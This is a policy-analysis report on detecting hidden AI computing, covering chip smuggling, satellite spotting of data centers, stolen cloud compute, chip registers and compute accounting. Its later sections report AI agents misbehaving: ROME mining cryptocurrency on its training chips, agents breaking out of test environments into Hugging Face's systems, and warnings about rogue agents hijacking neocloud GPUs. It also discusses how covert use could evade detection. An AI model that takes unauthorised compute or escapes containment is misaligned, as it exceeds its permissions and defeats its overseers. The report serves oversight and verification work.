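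The detection rate is much less likely to carry over. Smugglers need suppliers, brokers and customers, any of whom might talk to the police or a reporter. Sellers also have to be findable to attract buyers. A government or company that secretly used chips it already owned would not need this market, and the chips might never cross a border. Even if investigators find 25% of smuggling, they could find a far smaller share of such projects. A secret project would still need engineers and technicians, who could also talk, but it could choose them more carefully than a smuggler can choose customers.

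Smuggling investigators also have legal powers that many outside observers lack. The Commerce Department could demand Nvidia's sales records, and Singapore's police could help it question people at Megaspeed. A government looking for a rival's secret project would usually have neither advantage. Customs data are more widely available, and the Megaspeed gap shows how useful they can be. But they don't help find chips that a country makes itself or bought long ago.

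Smuggled chips may be harder to find than a single hidden project in one respect. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, so many of the chips are probably in small clusters. A project that put 660,000 H100e in one place would need a very large data center, drawing about 700 megawatts at OpenAI's ratio of computing to power at the end of 2025. Searchers could look for that building even if they knew nothing about how the chips got there. Neither of Epoch AI's two estimates starts from buildings or electricity.

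## Can outsiders pick out an unexplained data center among the new ones?

Outsiders can recognize most large data centers from above and estimate their power to within about a factor of two. They have much more trouble telling which one is unexplained, because many ordinary sites also have no publicly known user. Searching for buildings still has a big advantage over checking world totals, because a cluster of 10,000 H100e is far too small to notice in a total but needs a building with about 10 megawatts of power and enough cooling equipment to remove the heat.

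### What gives a site away

Modern AI data centers produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually sits outside, on the roof or around the building. From above, it appears as rectangular units with fans on top. Epoch AI looks for these units along with a row of backup generators and a substation that connects the site to the grid. A warehouse or factory may have one of these features but rarely has all of them. The details vary between companies and countries. Substations in China often sit inside buildings, and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio includes weatherproof tents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

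What outsiders can identify depends on the resolution of the images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that identifying these features requires pixels of 50 centimeters or less, and that the small fans on some chillers require pixels smaller than 30 centimeters. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-meter pixels, which show cleared land and new roofs but not fans.

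Permits provide many of the remaining details. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit. The application gives the number and size of the generators and sometimes includes the owner's name and blueprints. Some developers also build their own gas-fired power plants. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, lists 59 such projects and finds that their permits often name the turbine models.

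Permits can reveal a builder's plans even when the builder has something to hide. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes a Bloomberg analysis of planned sites in western China. The operators had told local authorities in writing that they intended to use H100 and H200 chips, which US rules barred them from buying. The documents don't show that they got the chips.

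Electricity records are another possible source, if the utility cooperates. A data center draws a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines do too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. A utility can easily see a steady 10-megawatt load, but it can't tell from the load alone what the customer's business is.

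Searches seldom begin with a satellite image. Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. It knew the county, so it searched images of the area, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. It found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for Prometheus.

The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. The images are also expensive. Commercial prices start at about $15 per square kilometer, so photographing a country of 500,000 square kilometers once would cost at least $7.5 million. Most research groups could not afford that, though a government easily could.

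### From fans to megawatts

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that his team relies on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power. The team fitted its model of cooling capacity to the specifications of hundreds of products. From the capacity of each unit, it calculates

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

"IT power" means the power of the computing equipment alone. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

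One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 megawatts by standard conversions.

Most estimates are less accurate than that. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the equipment is running. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Where another estimate was available, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch AI had tuned the model using the same reference data, so errors at unfamiliar sites are probably somewhat larger.

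Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much bigger error. The team once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

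Combining several kinds of evidence reduces the error in estimates of a data center's power capacity. When the Federation of American Scientists studied xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, the cooling equipment implied anything from 200 to 500 megawatts, but the substations gave a better estimate. The local utility had published capacities of 8 and 150 megawatts for two of them, and a third looked about as big as the larger one, which suggests a total of 308 megawatts. The utility later announced 300 megawatts. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building. Owners, utilities or contractors had published figures for both sites, and fewer figures would probably be available for a secret site.

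### How small a site can outsiders find?

The best public test comes from Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, who in 2025 built a program that uses satellite images to classify whether a facility is a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the program's lower size limit could be anywhere in that range.

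Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of large sites in the sample or the rate of false positives. If there were 30 large sites, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10%. False positives could be a bigger problem in a real search. A program that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand would produce 1,000 false leads in a region with a million buildings. For comparison, Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, though they thought this was probably an undercount.

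Koopmanschap and Barten also work out what a site of each size would look like, assuming that each H100e draws about one kilowatt and that nobody tries to hide the site.

| Size (H100e) | Power | Visible cooling | Prospects for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Good |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plant | Mostly good |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much worse |
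| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Very poor |

A site with 10,000 H100e would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so cooling towers beside such a small building are unusual. But 3% of even a million small buildings is 30,000, too many for a cooling tower alone to identify the site. The size of its equipment should make the site stand out, since small commercial buildings tend to have compact units on the roof rather than tall rows on the ground.

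At 1,000 H100e, cooling equipment no longer distinguishes a data center, because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same chillers. A site with 100 H100e fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary American businesses use about that much power.

The one-kilowatt figure is a rough guide because computing per megawatt depends on the chips. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI and two kinds of Nvidia chip. The figures for Google's site in Nebraska come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026).

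| Hardware | H100e per megawatt | H100e in 10 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2023 | 515 | about 5,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 917 | about 9,000 |
| H100 chips only | 688 | about 7,000 |
| GB200 chips only | 1,211 | about 12,000 |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 840 | about 8,000 |
| Google Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 2,289 | about 23,000 |

These figures are for IT power. A facility's total power is typically about 1.3 times its IT power, so a site that draws 10 megawatts from the grid would hold about a quarter less computing than one with 10 megawatts of IT power.

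If satellite searches keep missing sites below 10 megawatts, the amount of computing that fits in a missed site will keep rising. At OpenAI's ratios of computing to power, it rose about 1.8-fold in two years. The detection limit for world totals rises about elevenfold in that time, along with the stock of chips, so a search for buildings loses sensitivity much more slowly than a check of world totals. Better algorithms weaken the search for buildings more than the rise in computing per site does. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and Thiergart use, algorithms alone give the most capable project that fits under 10 megawatts a ninefold gain in two years.

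### Finding a data center and finding an unexplained one

Identifying a building as a data center doesn't show that it runs AI. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images probably can't distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) tries to identify AI sites from public records of their infrastructure, but so few operators disclose what they run that the study has to treat an unlabeled data center as unknown rather than as non-AI.

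Outsiders also may not know who uses a data center. Google Omaha's address and owner are known, and there is a detailed estimate of its computing, but Epoch AI still marks its user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Because rental deals are so often secret, an unknown user is not very suspicious by itself.

A company's public statements about a site can also be false. In October 2024 the data center company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, that would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's announcements with satellite images and found that the company had broken ground by the time it said so. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. By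 then Khazna had changed its target for the first phase to December 2026.

Someone who believed the original schedule might have used OpenAI's ratio of computing to power to estimate that Ajman had about 90,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Those chips would then have seemed to be missing from the site, but the schedule in the press release was probably too optimistic.

Infrared images might help show whether a finished site is in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run and need cooling constantly. The satellite company SatVu launched an infrared satellite with a resolution of 3.5 meters in March 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists expects it to detect useful signs of activity at data centers. Such images could reduce the uncertainty about the lag between sale and use, but they don't show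 who is using the site.

### One covert site among thirty

Suppose that 300 large AI data centers open next year, all for legitimate uses, and that outsiders can't identify the users of 10% of them. If a covert project opens one more site, it is one of 31 without a known user, and an investigator who picks one of these at random has about a 3% chance of being right. If legitimate construction then grows 2.5-fold and the share without a known user stays the same, the covert site is one of 76 and the chance falls to 1.3%.

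Further checks can narrow the list. Suppose a check on suppliers or staff clears 90% of the innocent sites but clears the covert one 10% of the time. About three of the original 30 innocent sites would then remain, and each site still on the list would have a 23% chance of being the covert one. In the larger crowd, the chance would be 11%. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise these figures to 73% and 52%. Real checks are unlikely to be fully independent, since a confidential contract could make an innocent site look suspicious on both checks.

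The example also assumes that a covert site exists. If the investigator thinks there is a one in five chance of that, a random pick from the 31 has about a 0.6% chance of being right. A covert site with a believable public user would be among the 270 or so sites that seem to have an explanation, rather than among the 31.

On the other hand, 2.5-fold growth in the number of new sites is probably too pessimistic, because new data centers are getting bigger. If new computing grows 2.5-fold and the average site doubles in size, the number of new sites rises by only 25%, from 300 to 375, and the number of innocent sites that outsiders can't explain rises from 30 to about 38. Outsiders can also reduce that number by finding out who uses the sites, but they can't reduce the errors in a world total this way.

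Outsiders already have many data centers to sort through. SynMax, which sells forecasts based on satellite images, tracks 886 data center campuses with 372 gigawatts of capacity, according to its *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting*. Much of this capacity is presumably still in planning. Fast construction also makes images go out of date. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used aerial images to confirm sites, which was easier because many share a standard design, but it warns that some new facilities may not appear in the available images yet.

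### Would a large site stand out anyway?

These numbers may well exaggerate the difficulty, at least for very large projects. Epoch AI thinks the chillers that such a site needs are hard to hide. The sites it had studied by November 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt, which gives satellites many chances to photograph the work.

Cost also limits who could own a large unexplained data center. Epoch AI estimates that building one costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of power to computing capacity, a site with 100,000 H100e would need about 109 megawatts and cost roughly $4 billion. Few companies can spend that much on one project, and outsiders already study most of those companies closely. A 10-megawatt site would cost about $380 million, which far more companies and almost any government could afford.

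Neighbors notice large sites too. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but photographs taken in April 2025 from a plane hired to survey the site showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. An image from that October shows 12, fewer than the 15 it was by then allowed to keep permanently. xAI's turbines still attract attention, and satellite images commissioned by Cleanview show nearly 60 across xAI's two sites, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

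This argument is convincing for sites of 100 megawatts or more in countries with public permits and a free press. But in Memphis everyone already knew who owned the building, and the photographs revealed the turbines, not what the chips were doing. A government that builds on its own land could keep permits secret and discourage complaints.

Deliberate concealment makes data centers of every size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They add that concealment has been studied too little for them to be confident, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public research suggests.

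Baker and colleagues expect satellite images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. They also suggest checking the records of companies that supply data centers, which need many specialized components besides chips. Inspections could settle the example above fairly quickly if the host countries allowed them, since there are only 31 sites to visit. They are much less practical for finding small clusters, which could be in any of the 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, or in a building not listed as a data center.

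## Who would notice unexplained use of rented or borrowed chips?

Someone who rents, steals or borrows AI chips doesn't need to buy hardware or put up a building, so sales records and satellite images look normal. The people most likely to notice are those who lose something, such as a customer who gets a bill for somebody else's work, or an owner whose machines are doing a job that nobody approved. A customer who lies about what the chips are for but pays on time could go unnoticed for a long time, because nobody else loses anything.

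### Computing without a known user

The table groups Epoch AI's median estimates for the five best-equipped American developers and gives their share of the AI computing running at the end of 2025. The total depends on the deployment lag.

| User | Share if 16 million H100e were running | Share if 12 million were running |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI | 22% | 30% |
| Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16% | 21% |
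| Everyone else | 62% | 49% |

The last column probably overstates the five developers' share, because a longer lag would also mean fewer running chips at Google and Meta. Epoch AI's judgment that the five used less than half therefore seems right in both cases. Everyone else had between 6 and 10 million H100e.

Outsiders can put rough labels on some of this. If 16 million H100e were running, Epoch AI's figures imply that Google had about 2.4 million outside DeepMind, some of which it rented to Anthropic. Meta's recommendation systems may have used about 0.7 million, Chinese companies about 0.9 million, and Microsoft's service for selling OpenAI's models up to 0.4 million. Together these come to 4.4 million at most, since the table already counts the chips Anthropic rented from Google. That leaves at least 5.5 million without even a rough label, most of it presumably in clouds run by Microsoft,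 Amazon, Oracle and the neoclouds. Epoch AI suggests that this computing is likely used by smaller language-model developers, by companies running freely downloadable models, and for work on video, biology and robotics. These explanations are all plausible, and a covert user could give any of them.

Even the definition of a user is unsettled. If a bank uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, the computing could count as the bank's, Microsoft's or OpenAI's. Epoch AI says its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic could change by 10% to 25% depending on how it counts such services.

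Other public trackers have the same gap. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia chips by owner or operator and doesn't count tenants separately. Company accounts occasionally contain clues. Nvidia's annual report mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" that contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from its customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI. Only an enormous tenant would appear in a chip supplier's accounts this way.

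### What a cloud provider sees

Cloud providers know a lot more than outsiders do. Hyperscalers hold most of the records. Their share of the world's AI computing rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Even without reading a customer's code or data, providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how the customer uses the hardware. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) think this is probably enough to develop ways of telling whether a large job is training or inference, and how much computing it has used. It isn't enough to tell what data a model is learning from, or whether the customer has run a particular safety test.

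Suppose a company says it is training a model to design proteins, but is really training one to break into computers. Its provider would see a registered business, regular payments and the large training run the company said it would do.

Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers with banks, which have to verify their customers' identities and keep records. A 2023 US executive order called for similar requirements for providers with foreign customers, and for reports when those customers trained highly capable models. The identity checks didn't apply to domestic customers, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Identity checks would catch careless customers, but a front company could pass them because it has a real name and bank account.

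A customer can hide how many chips it uses by splitting its work among several providers. If it rents 1,000 chips from each of ten providers, each provider sees a medium-sized customer, and none sees a user with 10,000 chips. This would work well for inference, because copies of a model can run separately, but badly for training a single large model. Resale causes a similar problem, because a provider that rents chips to another cloud company may know only that company's name.

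Cost somewhat limits who could rent many chips. Renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to an index of actual transactions reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, 10,000 H100s would cost about $59 million for 90 days, or $240 million for a year. A government or a large company could pay that, but most criminals could not.

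Some customers rent access to a finished model instead of chips. The company hosting the model can then in principle read their requests, which are much better evidence of purpose than a record of how busy the chips were. Some hosts promise not to record requests, but Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, mention a finding that a number of them did so anyway. This is bad for customers' privacy, though the records might help an investigator.

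### Stolen accounts and the people who pay for them

The security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" in 2024 for using someone else's cloud account to run AI models. Unlike a customer who lies about its purpose, a thief leaves a victim with a bill. One software business with three developers usually spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. In February 2026, its account ran up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours, according to *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* in Tom's Hardware.

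Dividing the charges by the rental price gives a rough estimate of the hardware involved. At $2.74 an hour, $82,314 would rent about 630 H100s for two days. The true number was probably smaller, because the price of using a model also covers the provider's profit and other costs.

Smaller thefts can last longer. In the forum thread *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, another customer describes finding a $6,909 bill for about a month of use by somebody else. That amount would rent only three or four H100s for a month. Two victims' accounts are weak evidence, but it makes sense that people notice a huge bill sooner than a moderate one.

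The second case also suggests that the provider may not object. The customer says that the thief made more than a billion requests, 99% of which failed. Google's systems were evidently rejecting requests, but its support staff told the customer that unintended use generally counts as "valid usage" unless Google caused it. In a growing market, a provider sees many customers suddenly spend more, most of them intentionally.

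Bills also arrive late. InfoQ (2026) quotes a complaint that Amazon's cloud billing isn't close to real time, while a thief with stolen AI credentials can run up thousands of dollars in charges almost at once. Spending limits have failed too. Tom's Hardware describes a Google customer who set a $7 budget and woke up to an $18,000 bill, despite a $1,400 spending cap. A customer in Japan said a $44,000 bill grew to $128,000 after they paused the service.

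Even so, billing makes a large theft hard to sustain from a few accounts. A thief who wanted the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would need about 16 accounts as heavily used as the $82,314 one, and would have to replace each every few days. Taking three or four chips' worth from each victim would be harder to notice, but would require nearly 3,000 accounts. A criminal market already pools stolen access, and *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that by 2025 brokers were reselling it on an industrial scale.

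Some theft of computing produces no bill. Many organizations run models on their own servers, and some leave those servers open to anyone on the internet. Clark cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers in more than 130 countries, all running Ollama, a popular program for running models. Their owners pay for hardware and electricity whether or not a stranger is using the model, so they would see only a busier machine. In June 2026 Sysdig watched someone use one such server for about eight and a half hours to power an automated hacking tool. Sysdig could see what the tool was doing because it had visibility into the server, but Clark points out that owners of exposed servers usually aren't watching them.

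If each exposed server had a tenth of an H100's computing power (a guess, as many are probably ordinary office machines), together they would equal 17,500 H100e. That would be useful for running many copies of a small model, but nearly useless for training a large one, which needs fast links between chips. Gaming chips in these servers wouldn't be in Epoch AI's sales ledger, so their computing power could be missing from the world total as well as from the list of users.

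### An agent that used its developer's chips

When someone misuses an operator's own machines, no outside customer gets a bill. The best-documented case involves ROME, an AI agent that researchers trained on Alibaba's cloud to carry out software tasks. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how ROME used some of its training chips to mine cryptocurrency. ROME wasn't prompted to do this, and its tasks didn't require it.

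The researchers write that their first warning came from security monitoring, not from training curves, the charts that show how well a model is learning. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the logs, the team then saw that the agent had started the actions itself.

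So network traffic, rather than missing computing power, revealed the mining. Mining for profit requires contact with other computers, but an agent that used the same chips to run extra copies of itself inside the company's network might not have set off a firewall alert. *Let It Flow* says that the mining took computing away from training and raised costs, but doesn't say how many chips were involved or for how long. It also gives no sign that anyone noticed training slow down.

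A small diversion of chips is hard to notice in a large training run. The Meta run that was interrupted about every three hours used 16,384 H100s for 54 days. Losing 1% of those chips (164) would have lengthened the run by about half a day, a delay that could easily be mistaken for the effect of another hardware problem.

Outsiders knew nothing about ROME's mining until the researchers published their paper. The account takes up a few paragraphs in a long technical paper, and a company that preferred to keep quiet could have left it out.

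An operator also needs to know how much computing its staff and agents normally use, which can change quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the work done by coding agents for OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. At that rate, unapproved use equal to all of this month's approved work would look like one extra month of growth. The company could still trace each job to the person or agent that started it, which is a much better test than looking at the total. METR's finding that rogue deployments of significant scale would not have survived an active investigation depends on such records and on somebody deciding to investigate.

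Agents may also have an ordinary reason to take more computing than they are given. In a commentary on METR's report, Wiblin points out that developers usually set computing limits on tasks, so an agent trained to finish its work no matter what could benefit from extra resources.

### Does a shortage make misuse easier to notice?

When chips are scarce, someone is usually waiting to use them, so the owner or the next customer in line should notice diverted capacity. The roughly 30% rise in rental prices in early 2026 also made each stolen hour more expensive for the victim. At $2.74 per chip per hour, an owner who loses the use of 1,000 H100s gives up about $66,000 a day.

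Theft of computing is easier to notice when a cloud company has few idle chips. Suppose a small company has 10,000 chips and has rented out 98% of them. An intruder who takes 1,000 has to take at least 800 from paying customers, who will probably complain within hours. If the company has rented out only 80%, the intruder can take all 1,000 from the 2,000 idle chips without affecting customers, and the company will notice only if it checks what its idle machines are doing.

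A chip shortage is a much weaker reason to expect anyone to notice customers who pay, because they are using capacity the provider sold them, not diverting it. A shortage may make it harder for an unknown company to rent thousands of chips, because providers can choose customers with long contracts and a track record. But it also pushes respectable companies to rent from unusual places. Anthropic rents a whole data center from a competitor, so a start-up renting from an obscure neocloud doesn't look strange.

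Outsiders won't detect a paying customer from prices either, because renting 10,000 H100s takes less than 0.1% of the 16 million H100 equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025. They also can't measure prices precisely. The median advertised price was $3.53 in the week when the transaction index was $2.74, a difference of 29%. That gap was about as large as the whole price increase in early 2026.

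The shortage may also be ending. In June, demand for tokens still seemed to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The neocloud Nebius raised its hourly prices for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October 1, according to Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026). But by late November, sellers suddenly had a surplus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

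Rental prices that same month were mixed. In the week to November 28, the price of Nvidia's B300 fell 5.7%, but the B200 rose 4.7% and the older H100 and H200 also rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). It is too early to say that chips have become plentiful. If they do, more will sit idle, and the argument will weaken even for theft.

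### Sutskever's warning about smaller clouds

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist of OpenAI, warned in 2026 that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity and are the likely target of AI agents seeking more chips. He predicted that the next agents to go rogue successfully will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves, according to MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*. He urged neoclouds to greatly improve their security and asked companies with strong security models to help them.

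The warning followed an incident in which agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sourbut (2026) says in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems have now broken out of containment and into other organizations' computers. He considers a full escape still hypothetical, though perhaps near.

Sutskever's concern about security looks reasonable. Nanos and colleagues list recent breaches at Lightning AI, which rents out computing for AI, and at Fireworks, which hosts models for other companies. MindStudio adds that AI start-ups that began with other plans have been moving into the neocloud business, many with little experience of running one. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an actual case in which a malicious agent looked for other people's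 exposed AI models to use in a cryptocurrency-mining operation. None of these reports describes an AI system secretly running copies of itself on a neocloud's chips.

The owner of a neocloud would have less evidence than OpenAI did. MindStudio reports that investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face incident from the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI had kept. A neocloud doesn't normally collect its tenants' reasoning logs, and an intruder would have no reason to hand over its own. The owner would have to rely on security alerts, complaints from displaced customers and records of activity on chips that nobody had rented.

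Taking over an entire neocloud would be hard to hide for long, because its customers would lose access to their machines. Using a few hundred installed but unrented chips would be much harder to notice. An agent with money could instead pay for computing under a false name, as Bollinger and colleagues suggest, and the neocloud would have no reason to complain.

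## How far would chip registers, operators' records and power meters narrow the gap?

A register that follows chips from the factory would help find chips that go missing or end up at an unlisted site. In principle, it could let investigators catch diversions as small as thousands of chips, rather than millions. Operators' records and power meters would help with known chips at known sites, but these methods are much less mature, and a power meter by itself rules out very little. Investigators would also need chipmakers, operators or governments to cooperate for almost all of this information.

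### Following chips from the factory

Very few companies can make the parts of a leading AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC uses those machines to make almost all advanced processors and also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate leading AI chips. Inspectors at those plants could list each chip before anyone could divert it.

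Owners would then report every sale and move, and Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check a random sample of chips throughout the chips' lives. Checking a sample is far more sensitive than subtracting one estimated total from another, which had a detection limit of 6 million H100e in the earlier example. Suppose that a register lists 20 million chips and 10,000 of them are missing. Inspectors who try to locate 6,000 randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the register grows to 60 million chips, they need to look for 18,000 to have the same chance of detecting the same diversion, which is more work but still feasible.

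Mistakes in the register would make the results harder to interpret. If one entry in 1,000 is wrong for innocent reasons, the sample of 6,000 will turn up about six missing chips before counting the diversion, which adds only three more. But inspectors can follow up each discrepancy, unlike a remainder in a world total, because it comes with a serial number and an owner who has to explain it.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking chips, restricting transfers and controlling factories would be technically sufficient today to keep new chips from going missing. Their assessment excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which could easily be harder to overcome than the technical ones. A complete register would also need China's agreement, because China makes some of its own AI chips.

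A register doesn't help with known chips at a known site, because every entry stays correct whatever the chips are doing.

### Growth helps, if tracking starts soon

Growth makes most kinds of outside accounting harder, but it helps a chip register by shrinking the share of chips sold before tracking began. If the stock triples every year, that share falls to a third after one year and a ninth after two. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if investigators track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement begins.

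Even as untracked chips become a smaller share of the total, their number falls only when owners retire them, and inspectors would have to confirm that the owners had destroyed them. If 20 million H100e were untracked and outsiders knew that figure to within 15%, the detection limit for these older chips would still be 6 million H100e two years later. Better algorithms would also have made those chips about nine times as useful by then, at the threefold yearly rate used earlier.

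Any delay is expensive. The table assumes that yearly additions to the stock keep growing 2.5-fold and that nobody retires any chips.

| Tracking starts at the end of | Untracked chips (H100e) | Share of the stock at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 6% |
| 2026 | 53 million | 15% |
| 2027 | 137 million | 40% |

Investigators could reduce the number of untracked chips by registering existing ones where they are. Scher and Thiergart think laws and the small number of chipmakers would help locate a significant fraction of them, but they know of nobody who has centrally tracked the millions of chips that already exist. Chips owned by large companies with published accounts would presumably be easy to register, and anyone who had already hidden chips would be the least likely to report them.

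### Location checks that already exist

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which reports on chips in data centers, is the nearest thing to a working register. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that neoclouds outside the United States must now use it to prove where their GPUs are. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Even if 100,000 Blackwells were reporting, they would equal about 250,000 H100e, or less than 1% of the computing that was probably running in early December 2026.

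The software judges a chip's location partly from signal delays. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply to a server in Singapore shows that the chip is fairly near Singapore. A slow reply shows much less, because networks also cause delays. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. The method can therefore often show that a chip is in the wrong country, but not which building it is in. That suits the enforcement of export controls, the use for which CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses location checks. The method would be much less useful against a government that moves chips across town.

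Scher and Thiergart warn that location checks depend on a secret key inside each chip. Anyone who extracted the key could make another chip respond in its place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to stop a capable state from doing so. The checks also work only on chips with an internet connection. A chip that never responds is suspicious only if somebody has a full list of the chips that should respond. Nvidia may not have had such a list for Megaspeed, whose purchases it reportedly undercounted.

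The US Congress is considering a broader requirement in the Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the annual defense bill. The act would require some way to verify where chips are, such as inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Nvidia's own rollout suggests that Foster is right about at least the simpler versions.

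The bill is weaker than a full register. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version covers chips exported to or moved within foreign countries, but not chips that stay in the United States, and it gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. On-site audits are only one option, and the text calls for them to be "periodic". Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, or else an owner can move things before the inspectors arrive. This seems right, given that the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly tried to deceive both auditors and a government inspector.

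### Adding up what known chips did

Compute accounting applies to known chips at a known site. An operator keeps a log of everything its chips did, and a verifier checks that the logged jobs really happened. The verifier adds up the confirmed work and compares it with what the chips could have done in that time. If too little capacity is left over for a forbidden project, the operator passes.

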